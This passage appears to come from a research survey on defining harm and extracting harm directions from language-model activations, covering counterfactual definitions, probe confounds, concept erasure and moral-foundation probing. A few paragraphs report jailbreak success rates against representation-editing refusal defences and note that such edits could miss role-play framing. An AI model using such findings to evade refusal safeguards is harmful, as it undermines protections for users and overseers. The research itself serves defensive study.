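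Preemption is the other main problem. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the heart attack apparently did him no harm. Hanna replies that even if the heart attack wasn't harmful overall, it was harmful in some respects and belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of his future.

Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, give a case in which this reply is harder to make. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he hadn't done this, he would have sprayed both eyes. Batman would therefore not have been better off in any respect without the act. Hanna has a separate rule for free acts, which compares what happened with a world where the agent doesn't perform an act of that type, such as trying to hurt someone. This rule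 gives the expected verdict that the Joker harmed Batman, but it makes the verdict depend on how we classify the Joker's intentions. De Villiers-Botha, in *Harm*, a later article with the same short title, argues that Hanna's defence fails and that omission and preemption cause trouble for the same underlying reason.

### Two formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a quantity. They compare an action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If the circumstances are x and the outcome is y, the harm is

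h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ under ā, given a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced, and U measures how well off the person is. Because of the maximum, only outcomes better than the actual one add to the sum.

Suppose half of all patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. The survival rates are the same, but treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero because nobody dies who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 because half of the patients it kills would have recovered untreated. Its expected benefit is also 0.1 higher (0.4 against 0.3), which is why the survival rates match. Richens and colleagues propose that an AI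 system subtract λh from its utility, where h is the harm and λ is the weight given to it. With a positive λ, the system prefers treatment 1.

Outcome statistics can't distinguish the two treatments, and a label often can't either. "The patient died after treatment" could describe a harm or a failed attempt to help. To tell which, an annotator would need to know what would have happened without the treatment.

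Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, d, in place of a default action. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome o is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused o rather than a better outcome o′: u(o) < u(o′).

Their test for causation lets us hold other facts fixed as they actually were. In the heart attack case, the cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Keeping the golf clubs fails the first condition, because Robin had no reason to expect any. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would harm Robin. Refusing to tip a waiter may likewise be harmful in the United States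 but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips.

A stricter version adds a third condition, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse. If a self-driving car injures its passenger by steering into a fence to avoid a more serious crash, it harms the passenger, but it strictly harms them only if a better option was available.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula in *Counterfactual harm* compares the action with itself and returns zero. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, and their definition can count this as harm because its default is a level of well-being rather than an action. But they give no general method for choosing that level. When an AI system misses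 an operable tumour, the family may compare the outcome with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with what the best available policy would produce. Instructions that specify the default might resolve such a disagreement, but adding more annotators won't.

### Bradley's case for doing without harm

Bradley concludes that moral theory should stop using the concept of harm. In his view, every tidy account of harm has serious counterexamples, which suggests that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" of different things. He also thinks judgments about harm are unreliable because people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong. He would instead state moral claims in terms that avoid these problems.

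Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing accounts doesn't show that the concept is a jumble. If moral disapproval distorts some judgments, theorists can discount those judgments, which makes a tidy account easier to defend. They propose that harming someone means adversely affecting their well-being. This handles the tear gas and the golf clubs, but they leave "adversely affecting" unanalysed and admit that their account is less informative than its rivals. It would give little help to a labeller deciding whether a missed tumour harmed the patient.

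Bradley's point about moral disapproval is a problem for harm labels even if Bradley is wrong about the concept of harm. If annotators call an act harmful partly because they disapprove of it, a dataset meant to record who ends up worse off will also record wrongness. It would probably be better to ask annotators about injury, consent, risk and blame separately, then extract a direction for each and measure how similar the directions are.

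### Four cases that separate the meanings

The table applies the four meanings to cases where they give different answers.

| Case | Risky to answer? | Offensive text? | Morally wrong? | Somebody worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon amputates a leg to save the patient's life | No | No | No | In one respect, but not overall |
| A locksmith asks how to pick a lock | Disputed | No | No | No |
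| A strong swimmer watches a child drown | No | No | Yes | Depends on the default |
| A man breaks a promise to water a neighbour's plants, but it rains | No | No | Yes | No |

The locksmith's request is disputed because the labeller sees only the words, and a burglar could type the same ones. For this reason, *WildGuard* (2024), which presents a tool for moderating chatbots, includes harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The request would probably count as harmless under its labels, but someone who worries about burglars might disagree.

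On the simple counterfactual account, the swimmer harms the drowning child, because the child would have lived if the swimmer had attempted a rescue. Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm if the default action is doing nothing, because that is what the swimmer did. Beckers and colleagues allow the absence of an action to be a cause, so on their account the swimmer harms the child if the default is that the child survives.

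The broken promise is wrong on most views, and BeaverTails lists betraying trust as an example of unethical behaviour, but the plants are fine. None of the four texts is offensive. A crude joke between friends, by contrast, would be offensive but otherwise innocent.

### What a direction trained on harmful requests can represent

A direction extracted from AdvBench or WildJailbreak probably tracks whether a request resembles those that chatbot developers want refused, which is useful for monitoring users. The direction could also generalise to new topics if the model has a common representation for requests that would help somebody do damage.

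The labels contain no comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and usually no victim, so they give no reason to expect the direction to detect the drowning, where nobody asks for anything, or to distinguish a life-saving amputation from a needless one. This makes the direction a poor goal for a planner like the hospital system in the previous section, whose plans could hurt patients through shortages and delays without anyone making a suspicious request.

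The model might still use one signal for all these things, in which case a researcher using the requests could find it by luck. Cases like those in the table can test this. A direction for wrongness should give high scores to both the drowning and the broken promise, while a direction for people ending up worse off should give a high score to the drowning but not the promise. A direction for risky requests may give a high score only to the locksmith. A fair test would need many examples of each case, in similar wording, because a single story about a drowning child could score high just for containing the word "drown".

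## Why a harm direction absorbs correlated features

In most datasets, harmful requests contain more violent words than harmless ones, deal with topics such as drugs and weapons, and often have the blunt phrasing of text that somebody wrote to be refused. A cue is a feature like these, which correlates with harm in the labelled texts but isn't itself harm. Cues get into a harm direction even if every label is correct and the model represents harm perfectly.

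### How the cue gets in

Suppose each activation is the sum of three parts:

h = y·a + c·b + noise

Here y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and c is 1 if the text contains the cue. The vector a is what harm adds to the activation, and b is what the cue adds. The noise has the same average in both groups. If a share p₁ of the harmful texts and a share p₀ of the harmless ones contain the cue, the harmful average is a + p₁b and the harmless average is p₀b, plus the same average noise. Subtracting gives

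v = a + (p₁ − p₀)b

The difference in means is therefore the harm vector plus the cue vector multiplied by how much more often the cue appears in harmful texts than in harmless ones. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't shrink the cue's contribution, because the number of texts doesn't appear in the formula. Each additional cue adds its own term, and weak cues add up. Twenty perpendicular cues as long as the harm vector, each 30 percentage points more common in harmful texts, contribute a combined vector about 1.34 times as long as the harm vector.

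*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) gives a more general identity that doesn't assume the parts add. It splits the covariance between activations and a label into one term for the covariance among texts with the same cue status and another for the covariance that comes through the cue. The second term grows with the cue's effect on activations and with its association with the label.

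### A worked example

Let harm add 1 along one axis and the cue add 2 along another, so that a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). Half the texts are harmful, and 95 per cent of the harmful texts but only 5 per cent of the harmless ones contain the cue. Then

v = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 2) = (1, 1.8)

A harmful text without the cue scores 1, while a harmless text with the cue scores 3.6. Harmful texts average 4.42 and harmless ones 0.18, so the natural threshold is halfway between them, at 2.3. Only texts with the cue score above it, so the classifier labels a text harmful based on whether it contains the cue.

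On new texts from the same source, the direction is still 95 per cent accurate. Accuracy drops to 50 per cent if half the harmful texts and half the harmless texts contain the cue, and to 5 per cent if the association is reversed. (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested a direction for grammatical number in the same three ways, and it scored 93, 50 and 6 per cent.) The problem is even harder to see from AUROC. Ignoring noise, AUROC is 0.9975 on the original data, because a harmful text with the cue still outscores a harmless text with it. It falls to 0.75 on balanced data and 0.10 on reversed data.

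### Dividing by the variance

The difference in means ignores how much each axis varies among texts with the same label. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.01 on each axis. Within a group, the harm axis has no other variance, but the few texts that break the pattern add 2² × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19 on the cue axis, for a total of 0.20. Dividing each entry of v by the variance on its axis gives weights of 1/0.01 = 100 for harm and 1.8/0.20 = 9 for the cue.

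| Text | Difference in means | Divided by variance | Divided by variance, perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and cue | 4.6 | 118 | 500 |
| Harm only | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Cue only | 3.6 | 18 | 400 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold | 2.3 | 59 | 250 |

With weights of 100 and 9, all four kinds of text fall on the correct side of the threshold, apart from very rare errors due to noise. The correction works because the exceptions make the cue axis vary within each group. If every harmful text contained the cue and no harmless text did, both axes would have a variance of 0.01, the weights would be 100 and 200, and the classifier would again rely mainly on the cue. No calculation on such data can separate harm from the cue, so the researcher needs harmful texts without the cue or harmless texts with it.

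In general, the correction is linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that this gives the same direction as the difference in means if both groups have the same covariance and vary equally in all directions.

The correction optimizes the detector for data like the training data, so the result isn't always a detector of harm. In the example, the correction stops working once the noise variance on both axes exceeds about 0.073. The harm axis is then so noisy that a cue that is right 95 per cent of the time deserves a lot of weight, if we expect the cue to stay that reliable.

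### Good detectors can point the wrong way

Even a detector unaffected by the cue may not point along the harm vector. Suppose the cue adds (1, 1) and occurs in half of each group. The difference in means is then the harm vector, (1, 0), but along this direction the cue raises a text's score by 1, just as harm does. The direction (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the harm vector, is a better detector because harm still raises the score by 1 and the cue leaves it unchanged. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) and *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) make the general point that a classifier's weights depend heavily on the features it must cancel out, and much less on the direction of the signal.

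Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, therefore corrected for covariance only when classifying texts similar to the training texts, and used the plain difference in means for steering. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, they extracted directions from true and false statements about cities, then used them to steer the model's verdicts on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The difference in means moved verdicts on false statements 77 per cent of the way to those on true statements, while a logistic probe's direction moved them 13 per cent of the way, although the two directions classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. This may help explain why the difference in means also steered better than a linear probe in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues.

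A probe can also pick up a cue it doesn't need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for the classifier that leaves the widest gap between two groups, which is where logistic training ends up if it runs long enough on separable data. Take four training texts, with harm on the first axis and the cue on the second:

- borderline harmful, with the cue: (0.5, 1)
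- blatantly harmful, without the cue: (3, −1)
- borderline harmless, without the cue: (−0.5, −1)
- blatantly harmless, with the cue: (−3, 1)

The harm axis alone separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, but weights of (1, 1.25), which count the cue more than harm, give the widest gap between the groups. With these weights, a new borderline harmful text without the cue, at (0.5, −1), scores −0.75 and is misclassified as harmless. The difference in means gives the cue no weight because the cue is equally common in both groups. The probe gives it weight because it helps separate the two borderline texts, and the texts that break the pattern are easy enough to be classified correctly anyway. Researchers who balance a dataset for a probe should therefore check that the balance also holds among the hard cases.

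### Balanced sets and matched pairs

If the cue is equally common in both groups, then p₁ − p₀ = 0 and the cue drops out of the difference in means. But researchers can only deliberately balance the cues they know about. For example, a dataset balanced for violent words may still have more drug-related requests on the harmful side.

Matched pairs can balance many properties at once, including some that nobody has listed. "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" share a verb and phrasing, so those features can't contribute to the difference. But their topics differ, and a thousand pairs of this kind would yield a direction that is partly about computers. Changing whether a text is harmful always changes something else in it. The method assumes that these other changes vary enough from pair to pair to average out.

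Researchers can also combine datasets in which a cue correlates with the label in opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark worried that a truth direction might track whether two words are closely associated, as "Beijing" and "China" are. They added negated statements, which tend to be false when the words are closely associated. Probes trained on both sets generalised better, although for the city statements most of the improvement was on other sentences containing "not". For harm, a set with the cue in 95 per cent of harmful and 5 per cent of harmless texts could be combined with an equally large set with the percentages reversed. The second set might include harmful requests in polite technical language and harmless ones from people discussing violent video games.

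### Removing a known cue

A researcher who can label the cue can try to delete it from the activations and extract harm from what remains. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a property better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with the property as without it. The paper also gives a formula for the smallest change that makes the averages equal, which prevents any linear classifier from detecting the cue.

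The cue's direction also absorbs harm, for the same reason that the harm direction absorbs the cue. In the worked example, texts with the cue differ from texts without it by (0.9, 2) on average. Removing that direction leaves only one combination of the two axes, 2 × (first) − 0.9 × (second). On this combination, harmful texts with the cue score 0.2 and harmless texts without it score 0. These two groups make up 95 per cent of the data, and the gap between them is now smaller than the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.22. In the other 5 per cent, harmful texts without the cue score 2 and harmless texts with it score −1.8, so the cue now counts as evidence against harm.

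He and colleagues prove that some such cost is unavoidable. If harm and the cue are associated, no linear score can do all three of these:

- differ on average between harmful and harmless texts
- ignore the cue among texts with the same harm label
- have the same average with and without the cue

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes an eraser that keeps the covariance between activations and a second label, which here would be harm. Work by He and colleagues shows that this eraser doesn't avoid the conflict either, because for a yes-or-no cue it removes the same direction.

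They propose giving up the third condition. The researcher measures the difference the cue makes separately among harmful texts and among harmless texts, and removes only those two differences. In the worked example both are (0, 2), so removing them leaves the harm axis intact. He and colleagues tested the method on image models, using chest X-rays in which 88 per cent of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. It restored most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under ordinary erasure, and it hid the tubes about as well as ordinary erasure did among patients with the same diagnosis. The method needs examples of all four combinations, labelled for both properties, and a researcher who has these could balance the data instead.

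### Comparing contexts

Researchers can also sort the texts into contexts, such as direct requests and jailbreaks, and look for a direction that works equally well in each. This doesn't require a list of cues. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* compares three versions of this approach. Invariant risk minimization penalises a classifier if rescaling its scores would improve it in some contexts, V-REx penalises differences in error between contexts, and GroupDRO gives extra weight to the contexts with the largest error.

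Suppose the cue matches the harm label 95 per cent of the time in direct requests and 70 per cent of the time in jailbreaks. A classifier that relies on the cue has error rates of 5 and 30 per cent, while one that relies on harm does about equally well in both contexts and so receives a smaller penalty. If the cue were 95 per cent reliable in both, the penalties would not favour harm over the cue. These methods therefore require the cue's association with harm to change between contexts.

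They also assume that the model encodes harm in the same way in every context. If the model uses somewhat different directions for direct requests and jailbreaks, requiring a single stable direction discards useful information. Karlekar and colleagues designed their method, CARE, to allow for these differences.

### Several directions can fit equally well

When harm and the cue always occur together, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1.8) all separate the training texts perfectly. The extraction method determines which one a researcher gets. Large models have many more alternatives. If each activation has 4,096 numbers and there are 144 training texts, there are at least 3,952 independent ways to change a probe without changing its score on any of those texts. Many of these changes probably make no difference on new texts either, but a researcher can't confirm that from the training data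 alone.

Steering might seem to settle the matter, since it tests what a direction does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it can't. For a small steering strength α, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by approximately

change = αJv

where the matrix J describes how sensitive each output score is to each number in the activation. If some vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then v and v + u have the same effect on the output. Nobody could tell by steering which of them was the model's own direction.

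Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the trait scores by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average, which is conventionally considered negligible. They conclude that steering results alone don't justify claiming that a vector represents a concept.

The conclusion seems right, but the experiments are weaker evidence for it than the algebra. In a separate check, the added vector changed the model's raw next-token scores by 54 to 105 per cent as much as the original steering had. The vectors were therefore far from equivalent, even though the trait scores didn't distinguish them. The estimate of how much of the activation space has no effect is also unreliable, because it comes from the activations for 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 dimensions even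 if the model uses more.

Finer measurements could therefore rule out some candidate directions. For example, two directions might both make a model refuse more often, while only one also makes it identify who could get hurt.

### Harm may not be a single direction

So far we have assumed that there is a harm vector to find. Suppose a story is harmful if a nurse gives insulin to a patient with low blood sugar, or withholds it from one with high blood sugar. Let the first number in the activation be 1 if the nurse gives insulin, and the second be 1 if blood sugar is high. Otherwise each is 0. The harmful cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the harmless ones are (1, 1) and (0, 0). If all four are equally common, both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference in means is zero. A fully trained logistic probe gives every story the same score. The activation still contains everything needed to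 recognise harm, and a later layer could combine the two numbers and store the result along its own direction.

Karlekar and colleagues also cite intermediate proposals, which represent a concept by one main direction with smaller perpendicular ones, or by a cone of directions. Another intermediate possibility is that a model could have separate directions for violence, fraud and cruelty. Whether it does is partly a question about the measured geometry of moral categories.

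Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* that harm is non-linear in real models. They trained small edits to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model so that it would refuse harmful requests. With two editing methods, plain illegal requests succeeded only 6.0 and 2.5 per cent of the time, but jailbreaks succeeded about 44 per cent of the time with both. A two-dimensional plot of the activations appeared to show a curved boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They also offer a theorem that perfectly erasing a non-linear concept destroys all useful information.

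The proposed remedy, COCA, trains the model to name the unsafe concepts in a request before answering. This is meant to concentrate the model's representation of harm in a linear subspace, where it can be edited. Average jailbreak success fell to 22.4 per cent with one editing method and 10.4 per cent with the other.

The theorem is false as stated. According to the theorem, any eraser whose output is independent of harm must change the activations more than replacing them all with their average would, unless it turns every activation into the same vector. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and the second records an unrelated style feature as 0 or 2 with equal probability. Setting the first number to 0.5 erases harm and keeps the style. The average squared change is 0.25, compared with 1.25 for replacing everything with the average. The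 proof wrongly assumes that an erased activation must be constant for each label to be independent of the label, when it only needs to have the same distribution for both labels. The theorem also doesn't assume that harm is non-linear, so a valid proof would have ruled out erasing linear concepts as well.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using information instead of squared distance and assuming a finite number of possible activations. Take eight equally likely activations, four harmful and four harmless. Identifying one takes 3 bits of information, of which 1 bit is whether it is harmful. An eraser that pairs each harmful activation with a different harmless one, and gives both the same output, removes that bit and keeps the other 2. The model might still be unable to use the remaining information, particularly if the eraser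 pairs unrelated activations, such as those for a bomb recipe and a bread recipe. Perfect erasure does lose useful information if harm is associated with something worth keeping, such as knowledge of chemistry, but this also happens with perfectly linear concepts.

Yang and colleagues' other evidence doesn't establish non-linearity either. The plot shows the two directions along which activations vary most, and groups that overlap or curve around each other in the plot may still be separable by a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions. A cue could explain the jailbreak results just as well. If the edits learned to respond to blunt phrasing, they would miss a request framed as role-play even if the model had a good harm vector.

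Replacing COCA's named concepts with one generic phrase made all six kinds of jailbreak more successful, so naming the concepts helps. This result doesn't show that the training made harm linear. The proof offered for that claim relies on an approximation and assumes that activations vary equally in all directions, which real activations don't. The covariance between activations and a yes-or-no label is also always a single vector, however the model represents the concept.

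A better test would be to train a new linear probe on direct requests and several kinds of jailbreak, with harmless examples of each, and try it on a kind of jailbreak it hadn't seen. If it worked, a usable direction would exist, and the earlier failures would be due to the training data. If it failed but a small non-linear classifier trained on the same texts succeeded, that would be good evidence of non-linearity, though only at the layer tested.

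## Probing studies of harm among other moral categories

Early work on moral directions looked for a single axis from wrong to right and did not try to separate harm from other wrongs. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and ran them through Google's language model BERT. They took the direction along which the results varied most as the "moral direction", although it accounted for only about 26 per cent of the variation. Scores along it correlated at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 online workers. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1 and "killing time" scored 0.4, so the score depended on more than the verb. But eating meat scored −0.6, the same as stealing, although the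 students were evenly divided about it and the online workers mostly approved.

The choice of verbs also mattered. When Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs at random, the main direction correlated moderately with human answers at best, and sometimes not at all. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to multilingual models in five languages. The models' moral biases differed between languages, but these differences did not necessarily match those between human cultures.

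### One moral concern or several

A single axis can't show whether a model distinguishes harm from other wrongs, because cruelty and theft both fall at the same end. Later studies therefore use Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concern into care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. Some versions add liberty/oppression. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as foundations that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as foundations that bind groups together.

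In their theory of dyadic morality, the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue instead that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm between people. On this view, someone who condemns burning a flag would see a victim, perhaps the nation or its soldiers, that others do not see.

If a model had one general detector for moral matters, the directions for the different moral foundations would be nearly parallel, with cosines close to 1. The cosines would be close to 0 if the model represented the foundations as unrelated. Intermediate values would mean that the directions partly overlap.

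### Six foundations in the OLMo models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate linear probe for each of the six foundations, mainly on a version of the open model OLMo-2 with about 1 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of sentences for each foundation. One sentence in each pair raised a moral matter, and the other was neutral but similar in length, grammar and topic. Thirty-two pairs trained each probe and eight tested it.

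The average cosine between the directions for two foundations was about 0.26 in the middle and later layers. At layer 7, the care/harm direction had cosines between 0.19 (with authority) and 0.26 (with fairness). If each direction has a part shared by all six and a part of its own, a cosine of 0.26 means that the shared part makes up 26 per cent of its squared length. By this measure, most of the care/harm direction is specific to care and harm. A larger OLMo-2 and the related OLMoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, gave similar values.

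Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic to test whether any six concepts would share this much.

| Directions compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts, each against its own neutral twins | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations, each against its own neutral twins | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts, all against the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

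The last row is a warning about baselines. Suppose two concepts have average activations m₁ and m₂, the neutral sentences average m₀, and all three vectors have length one and are perpendicular. The two directions are m₁ − m₀ and m₂ − m₀, so

cosine = (m₀ · m₀) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

Subtracting the same vector from two unrelated concepts gives them a cosine of 0.5. Using separate twins for each concept avoids this, which makes the cosine of 0.26 for the moral foundations more believable.

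It is less clear that the common part is moral. The non-moral concepts are a weak comparison because tense and topic have no reason to share a direction. Six related concepts, such as six emotions or six sports, might share as much as the foundations do. Reblitz-Richardson raises the possibility that the common part is emotional salience, since sentences about cruelty, betrayal and desecration are also emotionally charged. The study has no set of charged but non-moral sentences to compare them with.

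The samples are also small. Eight test pairs contain 16 sentences, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled pairs, care/harm was the least stable foundation, passing the stability threshold at 10 of the 16 layers.

Reblitz-Richardson also extracted a second set of directions from 30 published vignettes, five for each foundation, using the larger OLMo-2. The care directions from the two datasets had a cosine of only 0.19 at layer 12. Directions for different foundations within the same dataset were more similar, with average cosines of 0.41 in Reblitz-Richardson's sentences and 0.42 or more in the vignettes. Part of the reason is that directions from the same dataset shared a neutral baseline, and that an average of five vignettes is noisy. Still, the dataset seems to have affected a direction at least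 as much as the foundation did, which is another reason for caution.

The foundations did not fall into the groups that the theory predicts. Care clustered most consistently with sanctity, at 10 of 16 layers, perhaps because both involve protecting something vulnerable. At layer 7, care clustered with fairness instead. The statistical test of the predicted groups could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.10. The observed p-values were 0.40 or higher, which is no evidence for the predicted groups and only weak evidence against them.

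Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, care conflicts with authority when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If the model represented this dilemma simply as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane spanned by the two foundation directions. On average, at the best layer for each pair of foundations, only 12 per cent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations. The figure for planes of unrelated foundations was 4 per cent, so a dilemma's own foundations contribute something to its direction.

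The study interprets the remaining 88 per cent as a representation of moral conflict itself, but style and noise could account for much of it. The dilemmas are brief narratives, while the other sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style explained why dilemma directions clustered apart from foundation directions. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs, which adds noise to its direction and so lowers its overlap with any plane.

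### Moral wrongs compared with breaches of convention

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half are base models and half are instruction-tuned. The researchers expanded a published set of vignettes to about 200 one-sentence scenes for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. In a typical care scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play.

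The main comparison uses breaches of social convention, such as wearing pyjamas to the office, instead of neutral text. People generally treat these breaches as different from moral wrongs. The vector for each foundation is the difference in means at the last token between its scenes and the breaches. Subtracting the breaches should remove whatever both kinds of scene share, including somebody doing something others would frown on.

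The researchers then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation, posts labelled with the foundation scored higher on its vector than the comparison posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The best base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an average AUROC of 0.66, and for loyalty, the weakest foundation, the median across models was 0.56. These figures are from the layer where each vector worked best, so they overstate how well the vectors work at a typical layer. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was reversed at a third of the layers, though instruction tuning reduced this to 4 per cent. The paper describes the results as alignment with human moral perceptions, which is real but weak here, perhaps because Reddit posts are much messier than one-sentence scenes.

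The relations between foundations differed from those in OLMo. Sanctity had paired with care in OLMo, but it stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of these 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 models, and loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14. Care was fairly isolated. The two studies used different models, sentences and measures of distance, so it is hard to say which of these explains the conflicting results. Neither study found the groups that Moral Foundations Theory predicts.

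To see what the vectors contained, the researchers found the SAE features closest to each one and had GPT-5.1 describe the web texts that activated those features most. Human reviewers checked the descriptions. Some care features look like good candidates for harm, including one for graphic suffering that activated on an account of maggots eating a rabbit alive. Others look more like topics. A feature described as "large-scale suffering and atrocities" activated on the title of Christopher Marlowe's play *The Massacre at Paris*, and other care features covered internet filtering and pollution rules. One supposed fairness feature was about the strength of evidence in medical studies. A vector close to these features contains some of the subject matter of its training scenes as well as the moral concern.

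Steering produced the strongest results. While the model answered a moral questionnaire, the researchers added each vector to the activations, at up to 20 per cent of the activations' usual length. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose roughly in proportion to the steering strength, and fell when they subtracted the vector. Steering with the ten closest SAE features had an equal or larger effect in 17 of 20 combinations. The vectors did little damage to general knowledge, lowering accuracy on a standard exam by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

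There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of 68 out of 70. First, the researchers chose the layer with the steepest response among those where the response was close to a straight line, so the result means that at least one layer worked. Second, they scored each vector on its own foundation's questions, so a care vector that made the model agree more strongly with every statement would also raise the care score.

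A further experiment partly answers the second concern. The researchers steered with the difference between care and authority scenes and measured the effect on a separate questionnaire about general values. They expected concern for others to rise and attachment to tradition and conformity to fall. A model that merely agreed with everything wouldn't show this pattern. The changes went in the expected direction in 64 of 84 cases, or 76 per cent, though the cases overlap because two of the six measures are broader scores that include some of the others. The vectors therefore seem to affect something more specific than agreement, at least in most models, but in the base version of Mistral 7B every change went in the opposite direction.

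### Does the evidence favour moral pluralism?

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* presents the separate directions it finds as support for pluralism over the view that all moral judgment concerns harm. That conclusion seems too strong. Schein and Gray can accept that people distinguish betrayal from cruelty and still hold that people condemn both because they perceive harm in them. A model could likewise represent betrayal and cruelty along different directions and still base its verdicts on a common signal for harm.

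The dyadic theory would predict the common part of the OLMo directions if that part represents harm, but pluralists would also expect it if it represents wrongness or emotion. Neither study asked people how much harm they perceived in each sentence, which would help to distinguish these possibilities. If disloyal acts that seem more harmful also score higher on the common part, and emotional intensity doesn't explain the difference, the dyadic theory gains some support.

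Interventions could test the theories more directly. Both theories predict that deleting the care/harm direction would weaken a model's condemnation of cruelty, but only the dyadic theory predicts that it would weaken condemnation of betrayal and desecration by a similar amount. In a preliminary check, Reblitz-Richardson found that deleting a foundation's direction mainly affected text about that foundation. This mildly favours pluralism, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't compare the effect with that of deleting a random direction, and measured how the model continued a text rather than its moral verdicts.

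Even a clear result would apply only to language models. According to the 14-model study, the models' geometry isn't a direct test of how people think, since both the training text and later tuning shape it. The dispute still has practical importance for extracting harm, because if the dyadic theory is right about a model, subtracting other wrongs from harm will also subtract some of the harm.

### Fifty-five kinds of harmful question

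Harm might itself be several concepts. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful question, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They trained each probe on ten harmful questions and, as the safe comparison, ten prompts from Alpaca, a general set of instructions for training chatbots. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 55 probes' directions were almost the same. At every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 per cent of their combined squared length.

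For 55 vectors of equal length with average cosine c, the share that one direction can capture is about

(1 + 54c) / 55

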